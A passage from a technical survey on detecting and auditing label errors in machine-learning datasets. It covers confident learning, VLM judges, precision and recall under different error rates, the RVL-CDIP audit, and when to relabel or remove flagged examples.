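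Another reason to take proposals from a model that hasn't trained on the dataset is that a trained model may learn which objects the annotators leave out, and would then be unlikely to propose them. This apparently happened with RT-DETR, an object detector trained on KITTI's original labels. Its average precision (a standard accuracy score) was 78.5 against those labels and 27.3 against the corrected ones, while the score of Grounding DINO, which hadn't trained on KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4.

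### What counts as a correct box

The number of missing boxes depends heavily on the definition of an error. COCO is missing 16,219 boxes under the lenient definition and 2,685 under the strict one, which differ in how small an object may be and how many annotators have to recognise it. In the earlier study of pedestrians, the number of missing boxes ranged from 42 to 683 for the same images. Part of that range came from KITTI's "don't care" regions, where the original annotators had deliberately left objects unlabelled. A detector that flags a distant figure in such a region may be correct that a person is there without having found a labelling error, because the rules didn't require a box.

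For this reason, Penquitt and colleagues replaced the single class label with a *soft label*, which gives a probability for each class based on the answers of at least 11 people. These answers can be biased because the annotators saw a suggested class. For COCO's kitchen objects, the suggestion raised the average probability of that class by 17 percentage points, and a statistical correction removed a little over half of this increase. KITTI showed no such effect. AutoVDC's question also names a class, which may bias its judge in the same way.

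Soft labels describe uncertainty about the class but not about the position of the box. Measuring uncertainty about position would require several people to box each object independently, which the study lacked the resources to do. Without this measurement, how far a box can shift before it counts as an error is a convention, and the conventions conflict. A box with an IoU of 0.77 with the true box is a bad example in ClipGrader's training data but acceptable to the verifier in *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning*. In AutoVDC it would count as a match if DETR predicted the true box.

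Hidden objects raise a similar problem. When AutoVDC ran on KITTI's original labels, 39 of its 71 flags were real errors, mostly boxes around objects completely hidden from the camera. *AutoVDC* notes that such objects may still be present in the scene's 3D data. A box around a hidden car is useless for training a camera-based model, but it may be correct for a dataset that tracks every vehicle on the road.

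A project therefore needs written rules for hidden, tiny and crowded objects before it runs a detector. It also needs a tolerance for box placement, which it could set by having several annotators box the same hundred or so objects and measuring how much their boxes differ.

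## Measuring a detector's precision and recall on real data

Most of the precision and recall figures in the previous sections come from planted errors, because researchers who change the labels know which ones are wrong. These figures are a poor guide to how a detector will do on a new dataset, because researchers usually plant far more errors than real datasets contain, and planted errors are often easier to detect than the mistakes people make.

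### How precision depends on the error rate

Suppose a dataset has *n* labels and an error rate *e*, and a detector has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*. The detector flags *r* × *e* × *n* wrong labels and *f* × (1 − *e*) × *n* right ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both, and *n* cancels out:

precision = *r e* / (*r e* + *f* (1 − *e*))

The counts in *AutoVDC*, the method that has a VLM check bounding boxes, supply realistic values. The KITTI test set had 758 planted errors, about 30% of the annotations. The best version of the method removed 696 of them, along with 46 annotations that counted as correct. Recall was therefore 696 / 758 = 0.92. An error rate of 30% implies about 1,770 correct annotations, so the false positive rate was 46 / 1,770 = 2.6%. If both rates stayed the same on cleaner data, 10,000 annotations would give these results:

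| Error rate | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,760 | 182 | 94% |
| 10% | 920 | 234 | 80% |
| 5% | 460 | 247 | 65% |
| 1% | 92 | 257 | 26% |

The number of false alarms changes little because most labels are right in every row, while the number of real errors falls by a factor of 30. At least half of the flags are right only if the false positive rate is at most *r* × *e* / (1 − *e*). With a recall *r* of 0.92 and an error rate *e* of 1%, that limit is 0.93%, about a third of the rate above.

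Even a detector with a nearly perfect score can have low precision when errors are rarer than in its test set. *SELECT* (2025) presents a detector that finds wrong transcriptions of photographed words. It reports an F1 of 98.45% on a test set of 892,000 images, half of which had planted errors. If precision and recall were equal, the false positive rate was 1.55%. At an error rate of 1%, the detector's precision would then be 39%.

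*AutoVDC* also varied the share of planted errors from 5% to 30%. Recall stayed about the same, but precision fell when fewer errors were planted, as the formula predicts. On KITTI's original labels, 39 of the 71 flags were real errors, a precision of 55%. With so few flags, the 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 66%.

That result is better than the formula predicts. The test set has roughly 2,500 annotations, so 39 detected errors at a recall of 0.92 would mean an original error rate of about 1.7%. With that error rate and a false positive rate of 2.6%, precision should have been only 38%.

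The likely explanation is that some of the 46 apparent false alarms in the planted test were real errors already in KITTI. The method flagged the 39 original errors consistently at different planted rates. If the planting left 70% of them untouched, about 27 of the 46 flags were correct, and the actual false positive rate was nearer 1.1%. The run on the original labels gives a similar rate of 1.3%, with 32 false alarms in about 2,460 correct annotations. With a 1.3% false positive rate, precision would be 79% if 5% of labels were wrong and 42% if 1% were, both still far below 94%.

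Planting errors in a dataset that already has label errors can make a detector look worse than it is. The effect is largest when few errors are planted, because the original errors then make up a larger share of the flagged examples.

### Planted errors and human errors

The formula assumes that recall and the false positive rate carry over from planted errors to natural ones, which they often don't. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, studied the difference with text. One of their datasets, TweetNLP, contains tweets in which experts labelled each word's part of speech. Crowd workers had later labelled the same words, so the researchers could use real human mistakes as planted errors. They describe three ways to do this:

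- Replace randomly chosen labels with labels from annotators who disagreed.
- Pick one annotator, copy all of that person's dissenting labels, and repeat with other annotators until the dataset has enough errors.
- Use the crowd's majority answer wherever it differs from the experts' answer.

They then trained a language model on the noisy labels and looked at its loss on each label. Random and class-dependent errors stood out with high losses. The losses of human errors varied much more and overlapped with those of correct labels. Real errors that crowd workers confirmed in IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, showed the same overlap.

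The third method produced the hardest errors to detect. Chong and colleagues had their best detector, an average of three language models, flag as many words as there were errors, which makes precision and recall equal. Both were 66% when 5% of the labels came from dissenting workers, but 48% when 20% came from the crowd's majority. Precision would normally rise with the error rate, but here it fell, probably because the crowd repeated the same mistakes and the models learned them.

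Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets*, made a similar comparison with images. They changed labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in three ways: at random, to a single fixed wrong label for each class, and to the wrong class that a trained classifier rated most probable. For human errors, they used the labels of one annotator per image.

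The table gives F1 scores on CIFAR-100. "CLIP class" flags an image if its CLIP similarity to another class name is higher than to its given label. SEMD is the researchers' own method, which applies confident learning to a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings. The confident learning column uses a CLIP image encoder fine-tuned on the noisy labels. The last column is the F1 of flagging every image, which follows from the error rate.

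| Errors | CLIP class | Confident learning | SEMD | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, random | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 30%, one wrong label per class | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| 10%, classifier's choice | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 40%, human | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

The scores in different rows aren't comparable because the error rates differ, but detectors can be compared within a row. With 60% random errors, confident learning's 0.73 is slightly worse than flagging everything. SEMD leads or ties on every kind of planted error, but it has no advantage on human errors, where the CLIP comparison does best. A ranking based on planted errors can therefore fail to predict which detector will work best on natural ones. The CLIP comparison came last on human errors in CIFAR-10, so its result here doesn't show that CLIP is better in general.

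One response has been to plant a wider range of errors. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) introduced a common test environment for images, text, tables and time series because earlier evaluations were too inconsistent to guide the choice of method. Its seven kinds of noise include random errors, errors that depend on the class or the individual example, and errors from the three methods based on human disagreement.

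Automated labelling is another source of realistic errors. The 19 datasets that Chibane and colleagues used come with labelling rules, which are simple functions that use an example's features to propose a label or abstain. Combining the rules' outputs produces errors that cluster where the rules conflict or don't apply. These errors resemble those in datasets labelled by automated rules or by many less knowledgeable annotators, but labels from careful reviewers may contain quite different errors.

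### A benchmark of natural errors

A newer approach is to have people check every example for errors, without planting any. *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) did this for 16,577 photographs of skin conditions covering 114 diagnoses. The original labels came from captions in two online atlases. Medical crowd workers judged whether each photograph's label was clearly wrong. The researchers combined these judgments using a statistical model that estimates each worker's reliability, and medical experts reviewed a subsample. *CleanPatrick* classified 32% of the labels as errors.

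They avoided using a detector to choose which labels to check, which would have biased the comparison towards similar detectors.

Confident learning had an AUC of 48% on this benchmark, slightly worse than chance. The best method, SelfClean, reached 58%. It compares images using features learned without labels, and it comes from the same research group.

These scores may not be typical of natural errors. Gröger and colleagues also tested SelfClean on CIFAR-10N, where it had an AUC of 61%. In *LEMoN*, comparing each image with its neighbours had an AUC of 98% on a version of the same dataset. Such a large gap suggests that the set-up partly explains the poor results.

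The reference answers are uncertain too. Crowd workers agreed less about label errors than about duplicate or irrelevant images, and many skin conditions are hard to identify from one photograph. A detector could correctly flag a subtle misdiagnosis that the workers did not consider clearly wrong. The benchmark therefore measures how well detectors find errors that a person would notice, which suits a project where people will review the flagged images.

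### How many flags people confirm

Checking flags by hand measures precision directly, without any assumption about the kind of error. In the original work on confident learning, Northcutt and colleagues checked a random sample of 500 flags from ImageNet's training set and found that 58% were label errors, images with objects from several classes, or cases where the classes overlap. They give no separate figure for label errors, so precision for label errors alone is at most 58%.

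Banbury, Njor and colleagues (2024), in *Wake Vision*, had much less success with confident learning. Their dataset has two classes, images with a person and images without one. They checked the images the method flagged and confirmed label errors in 81 of 632 in the validation set (13%) and 267 of 1,672 in the test set (16%). They concluded that the method required too much human work for their training set of nearly six million images. They paid crowd workers about $7,000 to relabel the entire validation and test sets.

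In the largest check, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller covered ten test sets using the same five-person vote as for ImageNet, though for QuickDraw and the Amazon reviews they checked only a random sample of the flags. The fourth column below applies a stricter rule that doesn't count flags where a majority chose both labels or where there was no majority.

| Test set | Flags checked | Confirmed | Confirmed, stricter rule | Confirmed errors, share of test set |
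|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 15% | 13% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 20% | 8% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 26% | 16% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 2,360 | 19% | 10% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (validation) | 5,440 | 54% | 32% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 75% | 51% | 10.12% |
| 20 Newsgroups (posts) | 93 | 88% | 29% | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 55% | 13% | 2.90% |
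| Amazon reviews | 1,000 | 73% | 30% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sounds) | 307 | 90% | not reported | 1.35% |

The workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average. The last column averages 3.3%, which is the paper's estimate of the error rate. This is a lower bound because it excludes errors that confident learning did not flag.

### Why the shares differ

Much of the variation comes from the counting rule. In the nine test sets with a breakdown, the average share of confirmed flags drops from 47% to 23% under the stricter rule. The drop is largest for newsgroup posts because the workers reached no majority on 43 of the 93 flags. The looser rule counts all 43 as errors, though disagreement may only mean that a post fits several groups or that the workers were careless.

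Careless workers greatly affected the measured results. Chong and colleagues had new workers recheck the same IMDB and Amazon flags, with four added safeguards, because some workers in the first trials had answered implausibly fast and disagreed with everyone else. The share of confirmed flags fell from 55% to 41% for IMDB and from 73% to 51% for Amazon, and agreement between workers rose sharply. The original workers had agreed on a correction for 302 of the Amazon reviews, but in the recheck a majority accepted the given label for 117 of them.

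The detector's false positive rate also varies across datasets. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet have almost the same share of confirmed errors, but precision on CIFAR-100 is half that on ImageNet. The method flagged about 18% of CIFAR-100's correct labels, compared with 5% of ImageNet's. Its classifier probably had more trouble with CIFAR-100's tiny images. On AudioSet, where precision is high, the false positive rate is about 0.2%.

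Some of the poor results are due to low rates of label error. On MNIST the false positive rate was below 1%, yet 85 of the 100 flags were wrong because there were so few errors to find. The same may be true of Wake Vision, whose validation and test sets were built from labels that people had already verified. Confirmed errors were only about 0.5% of the images.

The precision measured on another dataset is therefore a weak basis for planning a review. A project can learn more by checking a random sample of 100 or 200 of its own flags. The sample should be drawn from the whole list, since the highest-ranked flags are usually more reliable than the rest.

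### Estimating recall from a random audit

Recall is harder to measure than precision because it depends on errors that the detector did not flag. A complete review of the dataset, as in RVL-CDIP, would find them, but it takes as much work as the detector was supposed to save. The alternative is to check a random sample of the unflagged examples and estimate how many errors the rest contain.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller tested a label-error detector on ImageNet's validation set. With help from an experienced labeller, they examined one unflagged image from each of the 1,000 classes and one flagged image from each of the 934 classes that had any. They found errors in 386 of the flagged images (41.3%) and 160 of the unflagged ones (16.0%).

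The detector had flagged 5,440 images and left 44,560 unflagged. Scaling up the two shares gives:

errors among flagged images = 5,440 × 0.413 = 2,248

errors among unflagged images = 44,560 × 0.160 = 7,130

recall = 2,248 / (2,248 + 7,130) = 24%

The audit covered about one in six flagged images but only one in 45 unflagged ones, so dividing the errors found in the flagged sample by all the errors found (386 / 546 = 71%) overstates recall.

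The calculation above implies that the detector missed about 76% of ImageNet's label errors. The paper puts this figure at about 14%, but that is the share of *all* images that were mislabelled and not flagged.

To find the uncertainty, first calculate a relative standard error for each sample, where *p* is the share of wrong labels:

relative standard error = √((1 − *p*) / number of errors found)

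This gives √(0.587 / 386) = 0.039 for the flagged images and √(0.84 / 160) = 0.072 for the unflagged ones. The standard error of recall is then approximately:

recall × (1 − recall) × √(0.039² + 0.072²) = 0.24 × 0.76 × 0.082 = 0.015

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 21% to 27%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged sample, which contained fewer errors.

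The interval covers chance variation in the samples but not the bias from choosing one flagged image per class, which gave too little weight to classes with many flags. Crowd workers confirmed 54% of all flags but 49% of those in the sample. Raising the reviewers' confirmation rate of 41.3% in the same proportion would increase the recall estimate to about 26%.

The definition of an error matters much more. Under the stricter rule, which leaves out images that show both classes, 28.3% of the flagged images and 6.9% of the unflagged ones are mislabeled. Recall rises to 33% (interval 28% to 39%), and the estimated error rate of the validation set falls from 19% to 9%.

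### When errors are rare

ImageNet is a favourable case for estimating recall because so many unflagged labels were wrong. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 labels, 1% of them wrong, and a detector has the recall of 0.92 and false positive rate of 2.6% from the first table. It flags 920 of the 1,000 errors and leaves 80 among 96,506 unflagged examples. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged examples would contain less than one error on average, and would contain none 44% of the time.

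If a sample of *m* examples contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 / *m*, with 95% confidence. Here that allows for 290 missed errors, so an audit that finds none shows only that recall is at least 76%. Showing that recall is at least 90% would take an error-free sample of about 2,800 examples. If 80 errors were left, the chance of drawing such a sample would be about one in ten.

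A random sample of the whole dataset can provide a rougher check. Banbury and colleagues examined a sample of 500 images from Wake Vision's validation and test sets after the crowd workers had relabelled them, and found that 2.2% of the labels were wrong. If the error rate was at least that high before relabelling, the test set had more than 1,100 errors, and confident learning had helped to find 267 of them, less than a quarter. The estimate is very uncertain because 2.2% of 500 is only 11 images.

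Comparing detectors takes less work than measuring the recall of any one of them. If one detector finds 200 confirmed errors in a dataset and another finds 150, the first detector's recall is a third higher, however many errors the dataset contains. Chong and colleagues compare detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve because an inaccurate estimate of the total number of errors changes every detector's score by the same factor and doesn't affect the ranking.

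### Auditing a detector on one's own data

The following procedure measures precision and recall together.

1. Write down what counts as an error. Reviewers need separate answers for a wrong label, an image with several correct labels, an overlap between classes, and an image they can't identify. The project can then calculate its results under a strict and a loose definition without repeating the review.

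2. Choose the detector's settings and threshold before the audit. Anyone who adjusts them afterwards needs a new sample, because the detector will look better on the examples used to tune it.

3. Draw one random sample from the flagged examples and another from the unflagged ones. The unflagged sample should usually be larger, because errors are rarer there. If each sample covers every class in proportion to its number of flagged or unflagged examples, the shares need no further weighting.

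4. Mix the samples and hide which examples the detector flagged. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller did this, and also randomised whether the given label or the detector's suggestion appeared first. Reviewers who know that an example is suspicious may look harder for a mistake.

5. Have at least two people review each example separately and discuss any disagreements. Even in that small group, the reviewers initially disagreed on 23% of the images. A high rate of disagreement usually means that the labelling rules need work before the detector's score can mean much.

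6. Scale up each sample separately and calculate the intervals. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 20,000 examples. Reviewers find 100 errors in 200 flagged examples and 16 errors in 800 unflagged ones. Precision is 50%, with an interval from 43% to 57%. The dataset has about 500 flagged errors and 380 unflagged ones, so recall is 57%, with an interval from 44% to 69%. The estimated error rate is 4.4%. If the unflagged sample contains fewer than about ten errors, the formula for the interval becomes unreliable, and an exact binomial interval for the unflagged error rate is safer.

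7. Look at the errors in the unflagged sample one by one. If several have the same wrong label, the detector may be missing a systematic error, and a larger sample from that class will show how common it is.

The time an audit takes depends mainly on how hard the labels are to judge. Banbury and colleagues could check about 500 images an hour for the presence of a person, so the audit in step 6 would take each reviewer two hours at that rate. It would take almost 19 hours in total at the 67 seconds per image that the ImageNet reviewers needed.

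Planting errors before the audit is still a quick way to catch software bugs and rule out detectors that miss even easy mistakes. If the dataset includes individual annotators' answers, using the dissenting answers as planted errors makes the test more realistic than using random labels. The proportion of planted errors should be close to the expected error rate, which can be estimated by checking a random sample of a few hundred labels.

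## Errors that detectors miss

Confident learning looks for labels that disagree with a classifier's held-out predictions. This works well for scattered mistakes. But when annotators make the same mistake many times, the classifier learns it and predicts the same wrong label for held-out examples, so there is no disagreement to find.

### Why held-out predictions repeat the mistake

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 memos and 1,000 letters, and 200 of the letters have no letterhead. The annotators had no written rule for these and labelled 160 of them "memo". All other labels are right. A classifier that has learned exactly how often each kind of page receives each label gives these probabilities:

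| Pages | Labelled "letter" | Labelled "memo" | p(letter) | p(memo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 memos | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 800 letters with a letterhead | 800 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 200 letters without one | 40 | 160 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Cross-validation doesn't change this, because the same mistake occurs in every fold. The thresholds are:

t_letter = (800 × 1 + 40 × 0.2) / 840 = 0.96

t_memo = (1,000 × 1 + 160 × 0.8) / 1,160 = 0.97

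The 160 mislabelled letters have a probability of only 0.2 for "letter", so confident learning flags none of them. It estimates an error rate of zero, although 8% of the labels are wrong. Comparing each label with the most probable class is even worse, because it flags the 40 correctly labelled letters that have no letterhead. Ranking by margin also puts those 40 first.

If the annotators had instead made 160 mistakes spread evenly over all the letters, every letter would have a probability of 0.84 for "letter". The threshold would also be 0.84, and confident learning would find all 160 errors.

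Confident learning assumes that the chance of a label error depends only on the true class, as *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) notes, but here it also depends on the letterhead. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller describe two ways the method can fail. The predicted probability of the true class can fall below its threshold, or the probability of another class can reach its own threshold. They attribute both to errors in the predicted probabilities. Here the true class's probability falls below its threshold even though the classifier has learned the label frequencies perfectly, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't help.

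Methods that compare boxes with an object detector's predictions have the same weakness. *AutoVDC* acknowledges that its object detector may learn a consistent error pattern, in which case the VLM never reviews the annotations that contain it.

### The RVL-CDIP audit

The best evidence on how much missed errors matter comes from RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned tobacco-industry documents. Larson and Leach had seven undergraduate volunteers check all 400,000 labels over about two years. The volunteers answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether each page met the written criteria for its category. The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure" but only a sample of the "yes" answers, so the audit probably had more missed errors than false alarms.

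Larson and Leach based the first version of the criteria on 1,000 training pages from each category and revised it as the volunteers came across new cases. When two categories contained the same kind of document, they generally assigned it to the category where it was more common. For example, checks made up 8.8% of the "budget" pages they reviewed and 3.8% of the "invoice" pages, so checks belong in "budget".

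About 10.5% of the labels failed the criteria. Of all pages, 3.8% belonged in another category, 5.2% fitted no category, and 1.5% fitted more than one. The reviewers remained unsure about another 1.0%.

Many of the mistakes run mainly in one direction. The audit moved 3,253 pages from "letter" to "memo" but only 92 from "memo" to "letter". Of the pages it moved out of "scientific publication", 92% were news articles.

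One group of pages closely resembles the invented example. The collection contains 494 pages with the phrase "image not available", most of them placeholders for missing documents, and 375 of these are labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set. None of the 54 belongs in any category. Comparing labels with predictions could at best flag the 11 that have a different label, and it would suggest "advertisement" for those. More classifiers trained on the same labels wouldn't help.

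### How confident learning scored

Larson and Leach ran cleanlab on the 40,000 test pages. They used predictions from eleven kinds of classifier trained on the separate training set. Counting unsure cases as errors, the audit had found 11.8% of the test labels wrong. With default settings, the results were:

- an estimated error rate of 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the classifier
- precision of 40% to 57%
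- recall of 10.5% to 22.8%

LayoutLMv3, which uses a page's image, text and layout, agreed with the original labels most often and had the lowest recall. It predicted the original, wrong label on 76% of the 1,166 test pages with a corrected label, and the corrected label on 16%. A simple classifier based on word frequencies predicted the wrong label on 57% of them. Choosing the classifier that scores best on the dataset's own labels can therefore make error detection worse.

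Dropping the thresholds and flagging every page whose most probable category differed from its label raised recall only to between 24% and 38%, so most errors still went undetected. Precision was 38% to 53%.

The next table gives averages over the classifiers for seven of the 16 categories. The last column, the share of correct labels that the method flagged, is estimated from the other figures.

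| Category | Wrong labels | Precision | Recall | Correct labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 30.7% | 68.5% | 12.3% | 2.5% |
| Budget | 21.3% | 63.5% | 14.9% | 2.4% |
| Form | 16.5% | 47.7% | 30.1% | 6.6% |
| Scientific report | 13.2% | 31.9% | 23.8% | 8.1% |
| Email | 11.1% | 68.9% | 5.1% | 0.3% |
| Presentation | 6.3% | 29.3% | 40.2% | 6.8% |
| Résumé | 1.5% | 39.1% | 32.0% | 1.0% |

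The method misses 88% of the wrong labels on letters and 95% on emails. Someone who checked only the flagged pages would think it works best on these two categories, because more than two thirds of its flags there are right.

Along with unclear categories, identification codes from the litigation contribute to the low recall. These codes appear on 92% of the pages, and a classifier that uses only the codes predicts the label with 69% accuracy. The codes reflect where a page came from in the archive, which is related to its label. Erasing them from the test pages lowered the image classifiers' agreement with the original labels by 12 to 18 points on pages with uncorrectable or doubtful labels, but by only 2 to 4 points on the rest. The classifiers thus used the codes mainly to predict labels that the content didn't support.

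Near-duplicates probably contribute to missed errors too. About 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training set, compared with 48% of those the audit relabelled. If the near-duplicate has the same wrong label, the classifier has effectively trained on the test page with its wrong label. Larson and Leach did not measure how much this affected confident learning.

These results come from one unusually disorderly dataset, and Larson and Leach present the detectors' failure on systematic errors as a hypothesis well supported in a single case. The mechanism is general, but the size of its effect will depend on how consistent the mistakes are.

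### Do VLMs avoid the problem?

A VLM that hasn't been trained on the dataset has an advantage because it can't have learned the dataset's conventions. Larson and Leach asked several models that hadn't been trained on RVL-CDIP to categorize its pages. Each model's accuracy on all test pages and on the correctly labelled ones shows how it would perform as an error detector if every disagreement with the label counted as a flag. The models included SigLIP, a VLM similar to CLIP; Jev 1.13, a commercial model that picks from a list of options; and Llama 4 Maverick, which was given only the page's text.

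| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Confident learning, default | 40–57% | 11–23% |
| SigLIP, page image | 22% | 83% |
| Jev 1.13, page image | 34% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, category names only | 28% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with definitions | 34% | 75% |

The outside models disagree with most of the wrong labels, including many that the trained classifiers repeat. But part of their high recall comes from disagreeing with so many labels. Jev would flag 28% of the test set, and a model that guessed at random would have a recall of 94% and a precision of 12%. Outside models are useful here for finding errors that confident learning misses, but someone still has to sort through many false alarms.

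Other evidence shows that VLMs share some mistakes with human labels. In the ImageNet study by Kisel and colleagues, the original label was wrong for 2,972 images that contained an object from at least one class. The accuracy figures imply that GPT-4o gave the same wrong label for about 38% of them. EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, did so for about 61%. A check that flags labels GPT-4o disagrees with would therefore miss more than a third of these errors, even though the comparison leaves out most of the wildlife classes that are hard to tell apart.

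These figures may be too low. The annotators who produced the new labels saw a list of model predictions for each image. If a prediction led them to accept a wrong label, the study would count both the label and any model that predicted it as correct.

It is unclear how much of the overlap comes from pretraining. ImageNet's labels have long been public, so a VLM may have learned some of them from the web. Among three SigLIP models in the study, those that agreed more with the original labels overall also repeated a larger share of the wrong ones, from 43% to 48%. Exposure to the labels could explain this, but models can also confuse similar objects for the same reasons people do.

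There is less reason to suspect exposure for RVL-CDIP, because erasing the identification codes made SigLIP and three similar VLMs slightly more accurate but made every classifier trained on the dataset less accurate.

VLM judges may also accept annotations too readily. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined questions that VLMs had apparently answered wrongly and asked whether the model or the annotation was at fault. The majority of three human reviewers blamed a bad or ambiguous annotation for 15.7% of 127 questions. The paper reports rates of 2.6% with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 10.5% with Claude Opus 4.6. The gap between the human and VLM rates is probably exaggerated. The human sample deliberately included extra questions that a judge had flagged, while the VLM rates seem to describe a larger set, since neither matches a whole number of questions out of 127.

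### Definitions and specialist images

A judge given only the category names will flag many correct labels, because it doesn't have the dataset's labeling rules. In RVL-CDIP, "résumé" includes a few business cards, "presentation" includes press releases, and a handwritten letter belongs in "handwritten". Jev classified only 3% of the "handwritten" pages correctly from their text, and 49% when it had the image.

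Larson and Leach added category definitions to the prompt. Definitions based on the categories' actual contents raised Maverick's accuracy by 6.2 points, while dictionary definitions of similar length made almost no difference. The content-based definitions mainly reduced false alarms (see the table). The prompt mistakenly listed estimates under "invoice", whereas the final criteria place them under "budget".

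The benefit didn't carry over to about 1,000 newly collected documents, where the same definitions made no clear difference for Maverick and lowered the accuracy of another model, Qwen 3 32B, by 3.8 points. The definitions had evidently helped by describing how the original archive was organised, so a project needs definitions that match its own dataset.

Pages that fit no category are a different problem, because a model that must choose a category will always name one. Larson and Leach added "none of the above" to the prompts and tested four language models on the text of 2,909 documents from outside RVL-CDIP's 16 categories. Qwen had the best result, rejecting up to 64% of the documents, while Maverick rejected at most 8%. About half of RVL-CDIP's label errors are pages that fit no category, so a judge needs a way to reject every category, and its users need to test whether it does.

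A generalist may not be able to label a specialist image correctly from the photograph alone. Volkov and colleagues found an ImageNet picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" that shows a sidewinder. The two snakes evolved separately but look nearly identical to non-experts. The researchers confirmed the error by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A VLM might distinguish the two species, but its agreement with a crowd worker would be weak evidence that the label is right.

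### Correct labels that look wrong

Detectors also flag correct labels, much more often for some kinds of examples than for others. In RVL-CDIP, confident learning flagged about 8% of the correct labels for scientific reports but only 0.3% of those for emails. The higher false positive rate for scientific reports is probably due to the variety within the category, which includes test results, charts, research proposals and drafts of papers. Some of these resemble other categories, whereas printed emails look much more alike.

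Detectors can also flag correctly labelled examples from small classes, as Chibane and colleagues found with spam messages. They can flag correctly labelled examples of a type that annotators usually get wrong, such as the 40 letters in the invented case. Deleting all flagged examples would remove these along with the errors.

VLM judges also struggle with hard examples. The committee in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* contradicted 12 correct labels and called only 3 others ambiguous.

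According to *AutoVDC*, the apparently valid boxes that its judge removed from KITTI often belong to the "long tail" of rare or ambiguous cases. This is plausible for some, but others were probably errors already in the dataset. Someone has to look at the flagged examples to tell the two apart.

### Warning signs

A low number of flags doesn't show that the labels are good. With the original labels, confident learning flagged 2.2% to 6.6% of the test set, although more than a tenth of the original labels were wrong. When Larson and Leach retrained the classifiers on corrected labels, confident learning flagged 0.9% to 3.8% of the corrected test set, which overlaps with the earlier range.

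Looking for the same kind of content under different labels is more informative. Press releases appear in both "news article" and "presentation", and checks appear in both "budget" and "invoice". Searching for a repeated phrase, such as the one on the placeholder pages, can find hundreds of examples at once. Groups of near-duplicates with conflicting labels are also worth checking. However, neither search finds a mistake that annotators made every time.

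A large difference in accuracy between old and new data can be another sign of label errors. DiT, an image classifier trained on RVL-CDIP, had an accuracy of 92.8% on the original test set but only 71.2% on newly collected documents of the same types. SigLIP 2, which was not trained on the dataset, went from 54.0% to 93.1%. These changes are partly because the new documents look different from the old scans. But training DiT on corrected labels raised its accuracy by nearly 16 points on the new documents, compared with about 3 points on the test set, so the wrong labels had reduced its accuracy more than was apparent from the test set.

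### What the remedies can and can't reveal

Written criteria for each class are the most important remedy, because without them nobody can say whether a letter without a letterhead is a memo. Comparing labels with the criteria exposes mistakes, including those that every classifier repeats, but it can't show that the criteria are right. Larson and Leach note that another team would draw some boundaries differently, especially between letters and memos. Criteria based on the existing labels can also turn a common mistake into a rule. For example, this could happen if bank checks were assigned to whichever class already contains most of them.

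A random human audit finds errors regardless of what any model predicts, and it gives a good estimate of how many there are. In an earlier sample of 16,000 RVL-CDIP training pages, the error rate was 9.8%, including pages with several valid labels. The full review found 10.45% in the same part of the dataset. But the sample was less useful for finding patterns. The reviewers noticed that press releases were more common in "presentation" than in "news article" only after seeing many of both.

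An audit also can't reveal mistakes that the reviewers share. Volkov and colleagues point out that majority votes reduce random errors but not systematic bias. Their seven annotators all had European backgrounds and were not wildlife experts. For specialist classes, a few labels from an expert may help more than extra votes from people who share the same gap in knowledge.

Detectors help most when their evidence doesn't come from the labels under review. A VLM or a classifier trained on a separate, carefully checked set can provide such evidence. For confident learning, keeping near-duplicates in the same fold and first removing stamps, watermarks and similar clues can prevent some cases where predictions agree with wrong labels. These steps don't help when similar content is consistently mislabelled. An outside model can catch those errors unless it makes the same mistake or lacks the labelling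 rules.

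## Removing, relabelling or reviewing flagged examples

A team can delete a flagged example, replace its label automatically, give it less weight in training, or send it to a person for review. Each action can do harm when the flag is wrong, so the best choice depends on the detector's precision.

### The precision each action needs

For automatic relabelling, let *P* be the precision of the flags and *c* the share of real errors for which the proposed replacement is the true label. Out of every 100 flags, relabelling fixes 100 × *P* × *c* labels and spoils the 100 × (1 − *P*) labels that were right. The number of wrong labels falls only if

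*P* > 1 / (1 + *c*)

Even if every wrong label that is flagged gets replaced with the true class, more than 50% of the flagged labels must be wrong for relabelling to fix more labels than it breaks. Li and colleagues found that their label-swap method proposed the true class for 39% to 93% of the wrong labels, depending on the setting, with a median of 73%. The minimum precision is 58% at the median rate and 72% at the lowest rate.

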